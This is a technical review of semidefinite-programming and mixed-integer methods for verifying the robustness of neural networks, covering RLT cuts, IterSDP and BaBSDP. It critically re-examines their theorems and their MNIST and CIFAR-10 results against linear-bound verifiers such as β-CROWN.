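RLT-SDP does not improve the bound on the two-neuron network with margin 2.6 − y₁ − y₂. The SDP's false optimum there has y₁ = y₂ = 1.21 and satisfies all the cuts, so the bound stays at 0.19. Another product does improve it. Since y₁ ≥ z₁ and y₂ ≥ z₂, every true behaviour satisfies

(y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0.

At the false optimum, the matrix entries give −0.21 for this product. Adding the constraint raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.29.

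Lan and colleagues leave out products of this kind, stating that the semidefinite constraint already implies them. This is true only when both factors come from the same neuron. The product is then the squared length of a vector, which cannot be negative. For two different neurons, it is a dot product of two vectors, which can be negative. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, proved the same-neuron case and concluded that RLT only adds computation time.

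### The certified shares of RLT-SDP

Lan and colleagues summarise their results as an increase in the share of the first 100 MNIST test images verified, from 35% to 70% on a network with about 1,000 neurons and from 0% to 82% on networks with about 10,000. The two comparisons use different baselines, and only the first measures the effect of the cuts.

The smaller network has eight hidden layers of 100 neurons. The 35% baseline is LayerSDP with the same kind of neuron bounds. Batten and colleagues' experiment, which supplied the baseline, used a half-width of 0.026. Lan and colleagues' list of settings can be read as giving 0.015 for this network, but their baseline and PGD upper bound match Batten and colleagues'. RLT-SDP took about 10,800 seconds (three hours) per image, and LayerSDP took 7,119. Lan and colleagues estimated both times from five images, using looser neuron bounds from interval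 arithmetic. With those bounds, the cuts raised the share of images verified from 22% to 56%. The tighter neuron bounds added 13 or 14 percentage points to each method, and the cuts added about 35.

The larger network has seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or 7,168 in total, and was trained for certification. The half-width is 0.1, and RLT-SDP took 5,883 seconds per image. The 0% baseline, from the triangle linear program, is doubtful because the same table lists 80% for interval arithmetic, a figure Lan and colleagues took from the literature. A triangle linear program built on interval bounds includes all the constraints of interval arithmetic and adds others, so it can never verify fewer images. Either the two figures come from different set-ups or the linear program failed for some other reason.

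Lan and colleagues did not report LayerSDP's verified accuracy on this network in 2022. In 2023 they ran it with tighter neuron bounds, and its verified accuracy was 83%. The 82% therefore shows that an SDP can handle a network of this size, but not that the RLT cuts helped.

### Cutting off the current optimum

RLT generates its cuts without using the SDP's solution. Ma and Sojoudi solve the SDP and then look for a cut that its solution violates.

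For any choice of weights, let t be the weighted sum of the network's variables and let S be the corresponding combination of matrix entries for t². True behaviours satisfy S = t². The SDP enforces S ≥ t² but not S ≤ t², because the second condition is not convex. If t lies between l and u, a straight line gives a valid substitute:

S ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

This line is the chord of the parabola t² between l and u. Dividing the interval into pieces gives shorter chords that lie closer to the parabola, and each true behaviour satisfies the chord inequality for the piece that contains its t. The condition that at least one of these inequalities holds is not convex either, so the method looks for a single linear inequality valid on every piece. Each round has five steps.

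1. Solve the SDP and take its optimal values x and its matrix X of products.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of X − xxᵀ with positive eigenvalues. They give the weighted sums for which S exceeds t².
3. For each eigenvector, solve two more SDPs to find l and u.
4. Solve a linear program that searches for an inequality valid on every piece but violated by the current optimum.
5. Add the inequalities found and solve the SDP again.

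Step 2 of the published algorithm has the opposite sign. It searches for positive eigenvalues of xxᵀ − X, but there are none because the SDP constrains X − xxᵀ to be positive semidefinite. This is probably a misprint, since the experiments did produce cuts.

With k eigenvectors, each round solves 2k + 1 SDPs and k linear programs. Ma and Sojoudi tested the method on Iris, a dataset of flowers described by four measurements. For a network with ten hidden layers, the method took between 143 and 166 seconds per flower, with a limit of ten rounds. Solving the linear programs took more than half of this time, and Ma and Sojoudi hope to speed them up with specialised solvers.

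They claim that the relaxation gap shrinks to zero. Their main theorem proves that the bound never gets worse, and that it strictly improves if a cut exists and one of two further conditions holds, one of which is that the number of pieces goes to infinity. A separate lemma states that the bound converges to the true margin if the numbers of pieces and rounds both go to infinity and no positive eigenvalue is ignored.

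The lemma's proof does not establish that the gap vanishes, though a better proof may exist. It infers convergence from strict improvement, but a gap that shrinks from 1.5 to 1.25 to 1.125 and so on never falls below 1. It also assumes that with infinitely many pieces, some cut always removes the current solution. Suppose t ranges from −1 to 1 and the SDP returns t = 0 and S = 1. This point lies halfway between (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which can both be true behaviours. Any linear cut that keeps both points also keeps their midpoint, however many pieces there are.

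The experiments show that the cuts can help a great deal on small networks. The table gives the share of inputs certified.

| Hidden layers | Pieces | Plain SDP | With cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The sample may have been only five flowers per network, since the plots show five and the percentages are all multiples of 20. In the last row, the trace of X − xxᵀ, which is zero for an exact solution, fell from 514 to 70. The relaxation was still far from exact, but it was tight enough to determine the sign of the margin. The plain SDP had no triangle inequalities, so LayerSDP's cuts, which take much less computation, might have closed part of the same gap.

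### A non-convex SDP solved in convex steps

*Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) introduces IterSDP, which enforces S = t² directly, but only for one weighted sum in each of LayerSDP's matrices.

They build these sums from the neurons that are always active. For such a neuron y = z, so the sum of z − y over all the always-active neurons in a layer is zero. LayerSDP makes this sum zero but not its square. For every matrix except the last, t is a known constant, so the condition S = t² is linear.

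In the last matrix, t also includes the part of the margin that depends on the network's variables. Its value is unknown, which makes the condition non-convex. If the value were known to be m, the condition would again be linear:

S − 2mt + m² = 0.

In the vector picture, the left side is the squared distance between the vector for t and the point m·e.

IterSDP therefore sets m to LayerSDP's bound and corrects it iteratively. Each round solves a convex SDP that minimises the squared distance plus similar terms for the other layers. If the minimum is zero, IterSDP stops. Otherwise it increases m by the square root of the minimum and repeats. The new m never exceeds the non-convex program's optimum m*, because the solution that attains m* has distance m* − m and the smallest distance is at most that. Each round therefore gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the verifier can stop as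 soon as one is positive.

Lan and colleagues prove that the bounds increase towards the optimum of the non-convex program. This convergence result is sounder than Ma and Sojoudi's, but it has a different target. The non-convex program is itself a relaxation, since it enforces S = t² for only one sum per matrix, and its optimum can be well below the true margin. Lan and colleagues leave open how many rounds the method may need.

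The two-neuron network has no always-active neurons, so t = −(y₁ + y₂). In the SDP's false optimum, the components of the y₁ and y₂ vectors perpendicular to e cancel in the sum, so S = t² already holds. IterSDP would therefore stop immediately with the bound 0.19, although the true margin is 0.6.

Ma and Sojoudi had warned about this weakness in an earlier method that enforces the condition only for the objective. They expected ordinary SDP solutions to satisfy the condition already in many cases. In their tests, the method certified none of the inputs on the networks with 10 and 15 hidden layers. IterSDP can add more cuts because it also includes the always-active neurons, but how many more depends on the number of such neurons.

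Each round of IterSDP solves an SDP of about the same size as LayerSDP's. On the network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, IterSDP averaged 3,749 seconds per image and LayerSDP 1,414, a difference of 2,335 seconds. Yet Lan and colleagues report an average of half a round per image at 276 seconds per round, which would add only 138 seconds. The figures for several other networks are also inconsistent, so the total times are the better guide to how much computation the rounds add.

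### Cuts and splits for the same time

The table compares the methods on the first 100 MNIST test images. Each entry gives the number of images verified, with the average time per image in seconds in brackets.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Half-width | PGD upper bound | LayerSDP | RLT-SDP | IterSDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 91 | 75 (1,414) | 90 (3,297) | 83 (3,749) | 78 (238) |
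| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 86 | 35 (446) | 70 (10,800) | 47 (625) | 69 (461) |
| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 96 | 92 (3,180) | – | 94 (5,597) | 84 (190) |
| 7 × 1,024 | 0.1 | 89 | 83 (1,883) | 82 (5,883) | 86 (2,509) | – |
| 7 × 1,024 | 0.3 | 34 | 28 (404) | 26 (761) | 33 (817) | – |

The RLT-SDP figures come from the 2022 experiments, which ran on a different machine, and their times are the estimates with interval bounds. The other figures come from the 2023 experiments, so the two sets are not fully comparable. For the last network, the 2022 paper gives a PGD upper bound of 26%, taken from the literature, yet IterSDP later verified 33 images. No sound verifier can exceed a true upper bound on the same images, so the 26% bound must come from a different sample.

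Lan and colleagues write in 2023 that their new method, IterSDP, always gives a tighter bound than RLT-SDP because RLT cuts can be added to it. The version they tested did not include these cuts, and it verified fewer images than RLT-SDP on both networks with layers of 100 neurons (83 against 90 and 47 against 70).

Compared with splitting under linear bounds, the cuts did best on the networks with five hidden layers. On the 5 × 100 network, RLT-SDP verified 12 more images than β-CROWN but took about 14 times as long. Given that much time, β-CROWN could search a full binary tree less than four levels deeper, which might not have been enough to verify those images. On the 8 × 100 network, RLT-SDP took 23 times as long and verified one more image. On a small CIFAR-10 network, IterSDP verified 18 images in 4,264 seconds each, and β-CROWN verified 17 in 0.2 seconds each. These results are for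 the 2021 version of β-CROWN, which lacked the later cuts and branching rules.

If the verifier already uses SDP bounds, adding the cuts seems a better use of time than a first split. Splitting at the root means solving two more SDPs of nearly the same size, which brings the total time to about three times that of the root alone. In the 2022 tests, RLT-SDP with a fifth of its cuts took 1.1 to 2.6 times as long as LayerSDP, and it doubled the number of verified images on the 8 × 100 network. Nobody tested a single ReLU split on these networks, so this comparison covers only time.

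Ma and Sojoudi's cuts are closely related to branching, because dividing the range of t into pieces is the same as splitting on t. On the two-neuron network, a cut that is valid on both halves of the range of x₂ cannot raise the SDP bound above the 0.41 that halving gave, because it must keep every solution from each half. A cut does, however, leave the verifier with one problem instead of two. After ten cuts, the verifier has one SDP with ten extra constraints, while ten levels of full branching produce 1,024 leaves.

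Cuts eventually stop helping, because RLT has a finite list of products and IterSDP converges only to the optimum of a relaxation. A branching verifier can keep splitting until the relaxation is exact. It therefore makes sense to add cuts while they tighten the relaxation enough to justify the extra computation, and then branch. Lan and colleagues' branch-and-bound method does something similar. It adds a single chord for each of a set of eigenvectors computed from the network's weights, then branches to close the remaining gap.

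## The 2023 verifier that solves a semidefinite program at every node

BaBSDP, which Lan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in February 2023, is a branch-and-bound method that solves an SDP at every node of the search tree. The SDP is LayerSDP with one extra inequality per neuron, and each split tightens one of these inequalities instead of fixing a neuron as active or inactive. Lan is also first author of the IterSDP paper in the same proceedings, which tests the same networks on the same machine, so the two sets of results are easy to compare.

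### One negative eigenvalue per neuron

LayerSDP would be exact if S = t² held for every weighted sum t of the variables. Lan and colleagues show that one sum per neuron is enough.

Take a neuron with weight vector w and bias b, so that z = w·x + b. Its ReLU constraint y(y − z) = 0 has the quadratic part y² − y(w·x). Like any quadratic form, this is a combination of squares whose coefficients are the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. Lan and colleagues prove that the matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue. A direct calculation gives only two eigenvalues that are not zero, (1 ± √(1 + ‖w‖²))/2, and therefore

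y² − y(w·x) = μp² − λt²,

where μ = (√(1 + ‖w‖²) + 1)/2 and λ = (√(1 + ‖w‖²) − 1)/2. Here p and t are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs and output, with weights taken from the two eigenvectors.

The SDP replaces p² and t² with combinations of matrix entries. Let s be the one for t². Positive semidefiniteness guarantees that each is at least as large as the square it replaces, so the SDP's version of the constraint implies μp² ≤ λs + by. Substituting this into y(y − z) = μp² − λt² − by gives

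0 ≤ y(y − z) ≤ λ(s − t²).

The middle term is zero exactly when y = max(z, 0). So if s = t² for every neuron, the SDP's values correspond to an actual behaviour of the network and the bound is exact, which is the paper's first theorem. The eigenvectors depend only on the weights, so the verifier computes them once, before the search. Ma and Sojoudi's method has to find new eigenvectors after each solve.

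### The parabola and its chord

BaBSDP replaces the non-convex condition s = t² with the chord inequality from Ma and Sojoudi's method, s ≤ (l + u)t − lu, where t lies in the interval [l, u]. The relaxation allows every point (t, s) between the parabola and its chord. For example, if t lies between −1 and 2, the chord is s = t + 2. The region is widest at t = 0.5, where the parabola has height 0.25 and the chord 2.5, and its area is 4.5.

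A split halves the interval at t = 0.5. The chord becomes s = 0.5 − 0.5t on the left half and s = 2.5t − 1 on the right half. At t = 0.5, s must now equal 0.25. The region's maximum height falls from 2.25 to 0.56, and the total area falls to 1.125, a quarter of what it was. Splitting anywhere else leaves a larger area, which is why BaBSDP always splits in the middle.

The paper describes l and u as the smallest and largest sums that the separate bounds on the inputs and outputs allow. With these values, the chord adds nothing at the root. LayerSDP already confines the vector for each variable to a ball whose diameter runs from the variable's lower bound times e to its upper bound times e. A weighted sum of vectors in such balls lies in a ball of the same kind, whose diameter runs between the smallest and largest possible values of the sum. For t, being in that ball is equivalent to satisfying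 the chord inequality. The paper's second theorem correctly states that the new relaxation is at least as tight as LayerSDP, but with these intervals the two bounds are equal at the root. Any gain must then come from splitting, which replaces one ball with two of half the radius. Lan and colleagues did not report results for their relaxation without branching, which would have tested this.

The extra inequalities add little computation. A network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons gets at most 500 of them, while LayerSDP already has more than 20,000 equations.

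The search takes the open node with the lowest bound and halves the interval of the neuron with the largest λ(s − t²) in that node's solution. Unlike Anderson and colleagues' published procedure for input splits, it keeps both halves open unless one is infeasible, so a positive result is a valid proof.

### How the split differs from a ReLU split

In a real network, t increases with the neuron's input z, because the eigenvector gives w·x and y weights of the same sign. Halving the range of t therefore splits the range of z at some threshold. A ReLU split always divides that range at z = 0, which makes the neuron linear on both sides. A split on t usually divides it elsewhere, and the relaxation still treats the neuron as a ReLU on both sides.

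In the two-neuron example, let the margin be 2.35 − y₁ − y₂. Its true minimum is 0.35, but the SDP bound at the root is −0.064. Splitting the first neuron's ReLU gives SDP bounds of 0.35 in the inactive case and 0.04 in the active case. Both are positive, so the proof is complete after three nodes.

For BaBSDP, the first neuron has λ = 0.37 and t = 0.63z₁ + 0.46y₁, which ranges from −1.26 to 2.18. The midpoint is 0.46, which corresponds to z₁ = 0.42 in the real network. At the root's false optimum, t is 1.18 and s exceeds t² by 0.736. The chord of the upper half allows an excess of only 0.718 there, so the split narrowly excludes this solution. A nearby solution remains feasible, so the upper half's bound rises by less than 0.001 and stays at about −0.064. Halving the upper half again would limit the excess at t = 1.18 to 0.10. In this example, the t-interval must be halved more than once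 to have much effect.

The published rule for choosing a split can also run two SDP solves on an always-active neuron, which needs no split because the triangle inequality already makes its relaxation exact. The rule excludes inactive neurons but not always-active ones. Its score, λ(s − t²), is an upper bound on the neuron's actual error, y(y − z). The bound is close on the two-neuron network, 0.27 against 0.25, but an always-active neuron can have a large score even though its error is zero. For example, a neuron with z = x + 1 and x between −1 and 1 scores 0.35 when the vector for x is a unit vector perpendicular to e. Lan and colleagues chose the rule by intuition and left the best choice of split to other research.

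### Completeness as a limit

The third theorem states that the branching bound lies between the root's bound and the true minimum. It does not prove convergence, which Lan and colleagues claim "in principle". Their claim is correct when the property holds, and the inequality for y(y − z) can be used to prove it.

If the SDP's y exceeds the true value max(z, 0), the square of the excess is at most y(y − z). Since s − t² is at most (u − l)²/4, the excess is at most (u − l)√λ/2. If the search never ended, it would halve some neuron's interval infinitely often along an infinite path. That neuron would have the largest score at each of those splits, so as its score tended to zero, all the other scores would too. The bounds along the path would then approach the margin of a true behaviour, which is positive. But the verifier only splits nodes whose bounds are not positive, so the path cannot exist.

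The argument gives no useful limit on the size of the tree. On the two-neuron network, the error limit is 1.04 at the root and halves with each split of the neuron, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes seven splits. If N neurons each needed seven, the tree could have 2⁷ᴺ leaves, compared with 2ᴺ for ReLU splits. ReLU splits also make every neuron linear after a finite number of steps, whereas the t-intervals still have positive length however many times they are split.

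If the property is false, BaBSDP as published stops only when it reaches its iteration limit. It does not evaluate the network at any input, so it cannot find a counterexample. A small change would let it test the input contained in each SDP solution, with almost no extra computation. Without this step, BaBSDP does not meet the usual definition of a complete verifier.

### Results on seven networks

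Lan and colleagues tested BaBSDP on the first 100 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. MLP-Adv, MLP-LP and MLP-SDP are small MNIST networks from Raghunathan and colleagues, tested with a half-width of 0.1. The next three are the MNIST networks with five or eight hidden layers from the previous section. The last is a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, tested with a half-width of 2/255.

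The first table compares the semidefinite methods. Each entry gives the number of images verified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. SDP-IP is the original relaxation with one matrix for the whole network, solved by an interior-point method.

| Network | PGD upper bound | BaBSDP | LayerSDP | SDP-IP | SDP-FO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94 | 92 (2,161) | 91 (2,036) | 82 (12,079) | 84 (17,230) |
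| MLP-LP | 80 | 80 (284) | 80 (260) | 80 (50,733) | 78 (21,669) |
| MLP-SDP | 84 | 84 (6,800) | 84 (6,643) | 80 (43,156) | 64 (22,871) |
| 5 × 100 | 91 | 80 (1,379) | 75 (1,034) | 52 (6,760) | none |
| 8 × 100 | 86 | 47 (625) | 35 (446) | 22 (2,148) | none |
| 5 × 200 | 96 | 93 (3,875) | 92 (3,180) | 76 (25,850) | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 20 | 20 | 18 (5,315) | 17 (3,663) | 16 (7,804) | none |

The second table gives the methods based on linear relaxations. PRIMA uses multi-neuron constraints, and OVAL is a branch-and-bound verifier from Bunel and colleagues. A dash means no result was available.

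| Network | LP | PRIMA | OVAL | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 7 (2) | – | 11 (1.8) | 88 (8) |
| MLP-LP | 78 (0.5) | – | 20 (0.1) | 80 (0.1) |
| MLP-SDP | 6 (7) | – | 18 (21) | 76 (65) |
| 5 × 100 | 0 (2.8) | 51.0 | – | 78 (238) |
| 8 × 100 | 1 (4.4) | 42.8 | – | 69 (461) |
| 5 × 200 | 3 (6.3) | 69 | – | 84 (190) |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 20 | 0 (0.3) | – | – | 17 (0.3) |

On all seven networks, BaBSDP verified at least as many images as any other semidefinite method in the table. It verified more images than β-CROWN on five of them, the same number on MLP-LP, and 22 fewer on the 8 × 100 network.

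The paper's text does not quite match its table. The text lists 5 × 100, 8 × 100 and the CIFAR-10 network as improvements over earlier SDP methods, and says that BaBSDP equals LayerSDP on "the other three benchmarks". There are four others, and on two of them, MLP-Adv and 5 × 200, the table shows a gain of one image. The CIFAR-10 gain, which the text counts as an improvement, is also one image. The solver's numerical tolerance could account for a gain this small.

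Several baselines look weaker than they should. OVAL verified 20 images on MLP-LP, where the linear program alone verified 78. Branch-and-bound starts from a bound roughly as strong as the linear program's and can only improve it, so OVAL must have stopped too early or run with poor settings. The linear program verified no images on the 5 × 100 network, although Batten and colleagues' version verified 21% there. PRIMA's figures come from 1,000 images instead of these 100. On the 8 × 100 network, β-CROWN verified 62% of 1,000 images in its own evaluation and 69% of the first 100 here, which suggests that the first 100 are easier. BaBSDP's four-point lead over PRIMA on that network is therefore not reliable.

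### How few nodes the times allow

The times include only MOSEK's solving time, not the time spent building each SDP or computing the neuron bounds, which came from another verifier, VeriNet. BaBSDP ran on a 32-core processor, while β-CROWN also used a GPU. Lan and colleagues give neither node counts nor time limits.

The running times allow a rough estimate of the tree sizes. BaBSDP took between 2% and 45% longer than LayerSDP, although every split adds two SDPs. On the 8 × 100 network, the extra time is 179 seconds per image, or 17,900 seconds for 100 images. LayerSDP left 65 of these unverified. If it solved nine SDPs per image, one for each rival class, each SDP took about 50 seconds, and the extra time allows fewer than three splits per unverified image. The same calculation gives about six splits on the 5 × 100 network and twelve on the 5 × 200 network. Some of this time went on images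 with a counterexample, which splitting cannot verify. On the CIFAR-10 network, at least 80 of the 100 images were misclassified or open to attack.

Even this estimate assumes that the timing errors are smaller than the differences being measured, and they may not be. When Lan and colleagues ran LayerSDP on the same networks and machine for the IterSDP experiments, it took 1,414 seconds per image on the 5 × 100 network and 145 seconds on MLP-LP, compared with 1,034 and 260 in the BaBSDP paper. BaBSDP's extra time is smaller than these discrepancies on both networks. Four of the seven LayerSDP times are identical in the two papers.

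The 8 × 100 row shows BaBSDP's largest gain, 12 images, but BaBSDP and IterSDP have identical entries for this network, 47 images in an average of 625 seconds. Average times that agree to the second suggest a copying error, although two different algorithms could verify the same number of images. If the row is wrong, the largest remaining gain from branching is five images.

IterSDP, which adds cuts at the root, verified at least as many images as BaBSDP on all seven networks. RLT-SDP, which also adds cuts at the root, verified 10 more images than BaBSDP on the 5 × 100 network and 23 more on the 8 × 100 network, but it took much longer.

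### The break-even condition, row by row

If one SDP takes a ninth of LayerSDP's time per image, it takes from 29 seconds on MLP-LP to 738 seconds on MLP-SDP. β-CROWN took about half a millisecond per branch on the Base network, which is larger than most of these networks. At that speed, r is between roughly 60,000 and 1.5 million, so a semidefinite bound has to save about 16 to 20 levels of branching.

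The table below uses the measured totals instead of this estimate. The last column converts the ratio of the two times into the number of extra levels of a full binary tree that β-CROWN could have searched in the time BaBSDP took.

| Network | Images gained over LayerSDP | Extra time over LayerSDP | Images gained over β-CROWN | Time relative to β-CROWN | Extra levels for β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
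| MLP-Adv | 1 | 6% | 4 | 270 | 8.1 |
| MLP-LP | 0 | 9% | 0 | 2,840 | 11.5 |
| MLP-SDP | 0 | 2% | 8 | 105 | 6.7 |
| 5 × 100 | 5 | 33% | 2 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 8 × 100 | 12 | 40% | −22 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 × 200 | 1 | 22% | 9 | 20 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 20 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 17,700 | 14.1 |

The condition clearly fails on MLP-LP and the 8 × 100 network, where β-CROWN verified at least as many images in less time. On the CIFAR-10 network, BaBSDP verified one more image but took 17,700 times as long, and β-CROWN might well have matched it with fourteen more levels of branching.

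The best cases for semidefinite bounds are 5 × 200 and MLP-SDP. On the 5 × 200 network, BaBSDP verified nine more images than β-CROWN but took about 20 times as long. That much time would have let β-CROWN branch only four levels deeper, but it did not run that long. It took 19,000 seconds for all 100 images and failed to verify 12 that PGD also failed to attack. It spent at most about 1,600 seconds on average on each of those 12, less than half of BaBSDP's average over all images.

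In both cases, nearly all of the advantage was already present at the root. Without any branching, LayerSDP verified 92 images on the 5 × 200 network and 84 on MLP-SDP. Branching added one image on the first network, which took 69,500 extra seconds, and none on the second. It helped more on the 5 × 100 network, where it added five images in 34,500 extra seconds, or about two hours per image.

Running β-CROWN first and BaBSDP only on the images it fails to verify would take less time than running BaBSDP alone. On the 5 × 200 network, β-CROWN averages 190 seconds per image and verifies 84 of the 100 images, which leaves 16 for BaBSDP. If those 16 took BaBSDP's average time, the combination would average about 810 seconds per image instead of 3,875. The actual saving would be smaller, because the remaining images are harder than average. The combination would verify at least 93 images.

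### Later work

BaBSDP appears to have had no direct successor and no independent test, though later papers have suggested similar combinations. For example, *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) proposes replacing linear relaxations with semidefinite ones inside general mixed-integer solvers. It predicts that this would make exact verification significantly faster, especially for large input regions, but leaves the work to future research. The prediction depends on semidefinite bounds taking about as long to compute as linear ones, and in BaBSDP's experiments they took far longer.

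Deeper networks also create a numerical problem. Interior-point methods work best when the SDP is strictly feasible, meaning that some feasible matrix is positive definite. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that this condition is more likely to fail as the network gets deeper. BaBSDP's splits also bring the SDP closer to losing strict feasibility. The smallest eigenvalue of any feasible matrix is at most s − t², which is at most (u − l)²/4, so each halving of an interval divides this bound by four. After five halvings the bound is about a thousandth of its original value, and the solver may struggle at exactly the nodes where the relaxation is becoming tight.

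*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) uses SDP as an incomplete method and focuses on a more basic computational burden, the need to solve a separate SDP for each rival class. BaBSDP multiplies that burden by the number of nodes. With 100 classes, it would need to solve 99 SDPs per image before the first split.

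## Mixed-integer solvers: linear nodes for networks, semidefinite nodes for Max-Cut

Lan and colleagues wrote their own tree search for BaBSDP. A verifier can instead give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which draws on decades of work in branching, cuts and restarts. These solvers almost always bound their nodes with linear programs. Solvers for Max-Cut are an exception. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups to maximize the total weight of the edges between them. Several leading Max-Cut solvers compute a semidefinite bound at every node, so the problem is a useful test of which conditions favour such bounds.

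### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, described each unstable ReLU with four linear inequalities and a binary variable s:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ us,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s),  s ∈ {0, 1}.

If s = 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If s = 1, the fourth and second together force y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constants u and −l are just large enough to make an inequality redundant when it should not apply. Textbooks usually call such a constant M, so this is called a "big-M" encoding.

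The solver's linear relaxation lets s take any value between 0 and 1. y is then largest where the two upper limits meet, at s = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle relaxation.

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, so loose bounds never change the answer, but they weaken the relaxation and so enlarge the tree. For a neuron whose input actually lies between −1 and 3, the true output at z = 0 is 0, and the relaxation allows the following values.

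| Bounds in the encoding | Largest y at z = 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 and 3 (exact) | 0.75 |
| −3 and 3 (one constant M for both sides) | 1.5 |
| −10 and 30 (ten times too wide) | 7.5 |

If a neuron's input actually ranged from 0.5 to 3, the encoding would need no binary variable with exact bounds, because the neuron is always active. With looser bounds of −1 and 4, it would include a binary variable even though the neuron never switches.

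Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten bounds only where doing so can improve the encoding. They start with interval arithmetic and stop if it shows that a neuron is always active or always inactive. Otherwise they solve linear programs for the upper bound u and, if necessary, the lower bound l. They also remove any class whose score can never be the highest, then encode the largest rival score with binary variables, so one integer program covers all the remaining rival classes.

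They measured the effect of each technique on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a box of half-width 0.1. Each row after the first removes one technique.

| Version | Seconds computing bounds | Seconds in the tree | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
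| Bounds valid for every possible image, not just the box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.47% |
| One constant M for both sides | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

The third row excludes the 3,593 seconds it took to compute the bounds, which was done once for all images. With the same problem and solver, looser bounds multiplied the mean number of nodes by 340 in that row and by 670 in the last. The bounds in the last row probably took so long to compute because looser relaxations of the early layers leave many more later neurons undecided, and each of those needs its own linear programs.

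Solve time depends more on the number of undecided, or unstable, neurons than on the size of the network. Of two networks with the same architecture but different training, one averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. A residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, about 1,900 of them unstable, took 15 seconds.

### Why the nodes are linear programs

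A child node differs from its parent only in having one more binary variable fixed. A linear program's lower bound comes from nonnegative weights, one per constraint, that combine the constraints into a bound on the objective. The parent's weights remain valid for the child, so the dual simplex method can start from them with a bound at least as good as the parent's.

The two-neuron network with margin 2.6 − y₁ − y₂ shows how this works. The first neuron ranges from −2 to 2, so its upper limits are

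y₁ ≤ 2s₁ and y₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − s₁).

At the root, the best weights are one half on each. The s₁ terms cancel, which leaves y₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1, and the root's bound is −0.4. Now let the solver split and set s₁ = 0. With the old weights, the child's bound is still −0.4. Moving the full weight to the first limit, which has become y₁ ≤ 0, gives

margin ≥ 2.6 − (z₂ + 2)/2 = 1.6 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≥ 0.6,

and the solver prunes the node. The dual simplex method makes exchanges of this kind one at a time. Each one keeps the bound valid and never lowers it, so the solver can stop as soon as the bound is positive. After a single split, a few exchanges are often enough.

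An interior-point method benefits much less from the parent's solution. It needs to start well inside the feasible set, but an optimal solution lies on the boundary, where the method can take only tiny steps. The split may also have made the old solution infeasible. *Conic Mixed-Binary Sets* (2020) argues that off-the-shelf SDP solvers would take far too long on a mixed-integer problem with a semidefinite constraint, because they would have to solve each of the many subproblems from scratch.

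*Outer Approximation With Conic Certificates For Mixed-Integer Convex Problems* (2018) describes a common way to keep the warm start when constraints are nonlinear. The solver replaces them with linear constraints and solves a linear program at every node, adding more linear constraints as needed. Integer solvers also reuse information from one node at others. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), a report on an open-source solver, describes a new method that combines the linear constraints behind an infeasible node into a single inequality. This inequality is valid for the whole tree and would have revealed the infeasibility earlier.

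The quality of the solver matters as much as the encoding. On the 4,804-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 3.5 seconds per image with the commercial solver Gurobi, 19 with the open-source solver Cbc and 36 with GLPK, which timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Where verifiers still call an integer solver

Linear programs become slow to solve as networks grow. Bunel and colleagues identified them as a bottleneck for branch-and-bound, and Zhou and colleagues consider solving one for each neuron too slow to scale. Bound propagation on a GPU has replaced linear programs as the main source of bounds on large networks. It can also be warm-started, because each child node inherits its parent's α and β.

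Integer solvers remain useful on small networks, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. α,β-CROWN computes tight neuron bounds with optimised slopes, puts them into the big-M encoding and passes the result to an integer solver. This avoids most of the time that Tjeng and colleagues spent solving linear programs before the search. Bright can pass subproblems from its own tree to an integer solver, and Vibecheck includes integer programming among its methods. GCP-CROWN uses the integer solver only to generate cuts.

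### Tighter intervals from an SDP

A semidefinite bound could help an integer solver by tightening l and u before the search starts. Suppose a second-layer neuron in the two-neuron network has input y₁ + y₂ − 2.5. The upper bound on this input is 1.5 from interval arithmetic and 0.5 from the triangle linear program, so with either bound the neuron needs a binary variable. The SDP gave an upper bound of 2.41 on y₁ + y₂, so the input is at most −0.09. The neuron is therefore always inactive and needs no binary variable, which can halve the search tree.

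Ma and Sojoudi already compute intervals with two SDPs each, although their intervals are for weighted sums of neurons and serve to generate cuts for an SDP. For every undecided neuron in a network, the time would be considerable. One SDP on the network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons took roughly 50 seconds in the estimate from BaBSDP's running times. If half of its neurons were undecided, 800 SDPs of that size would take about 11 hours per image. (Those for the early layers would be smaller.)

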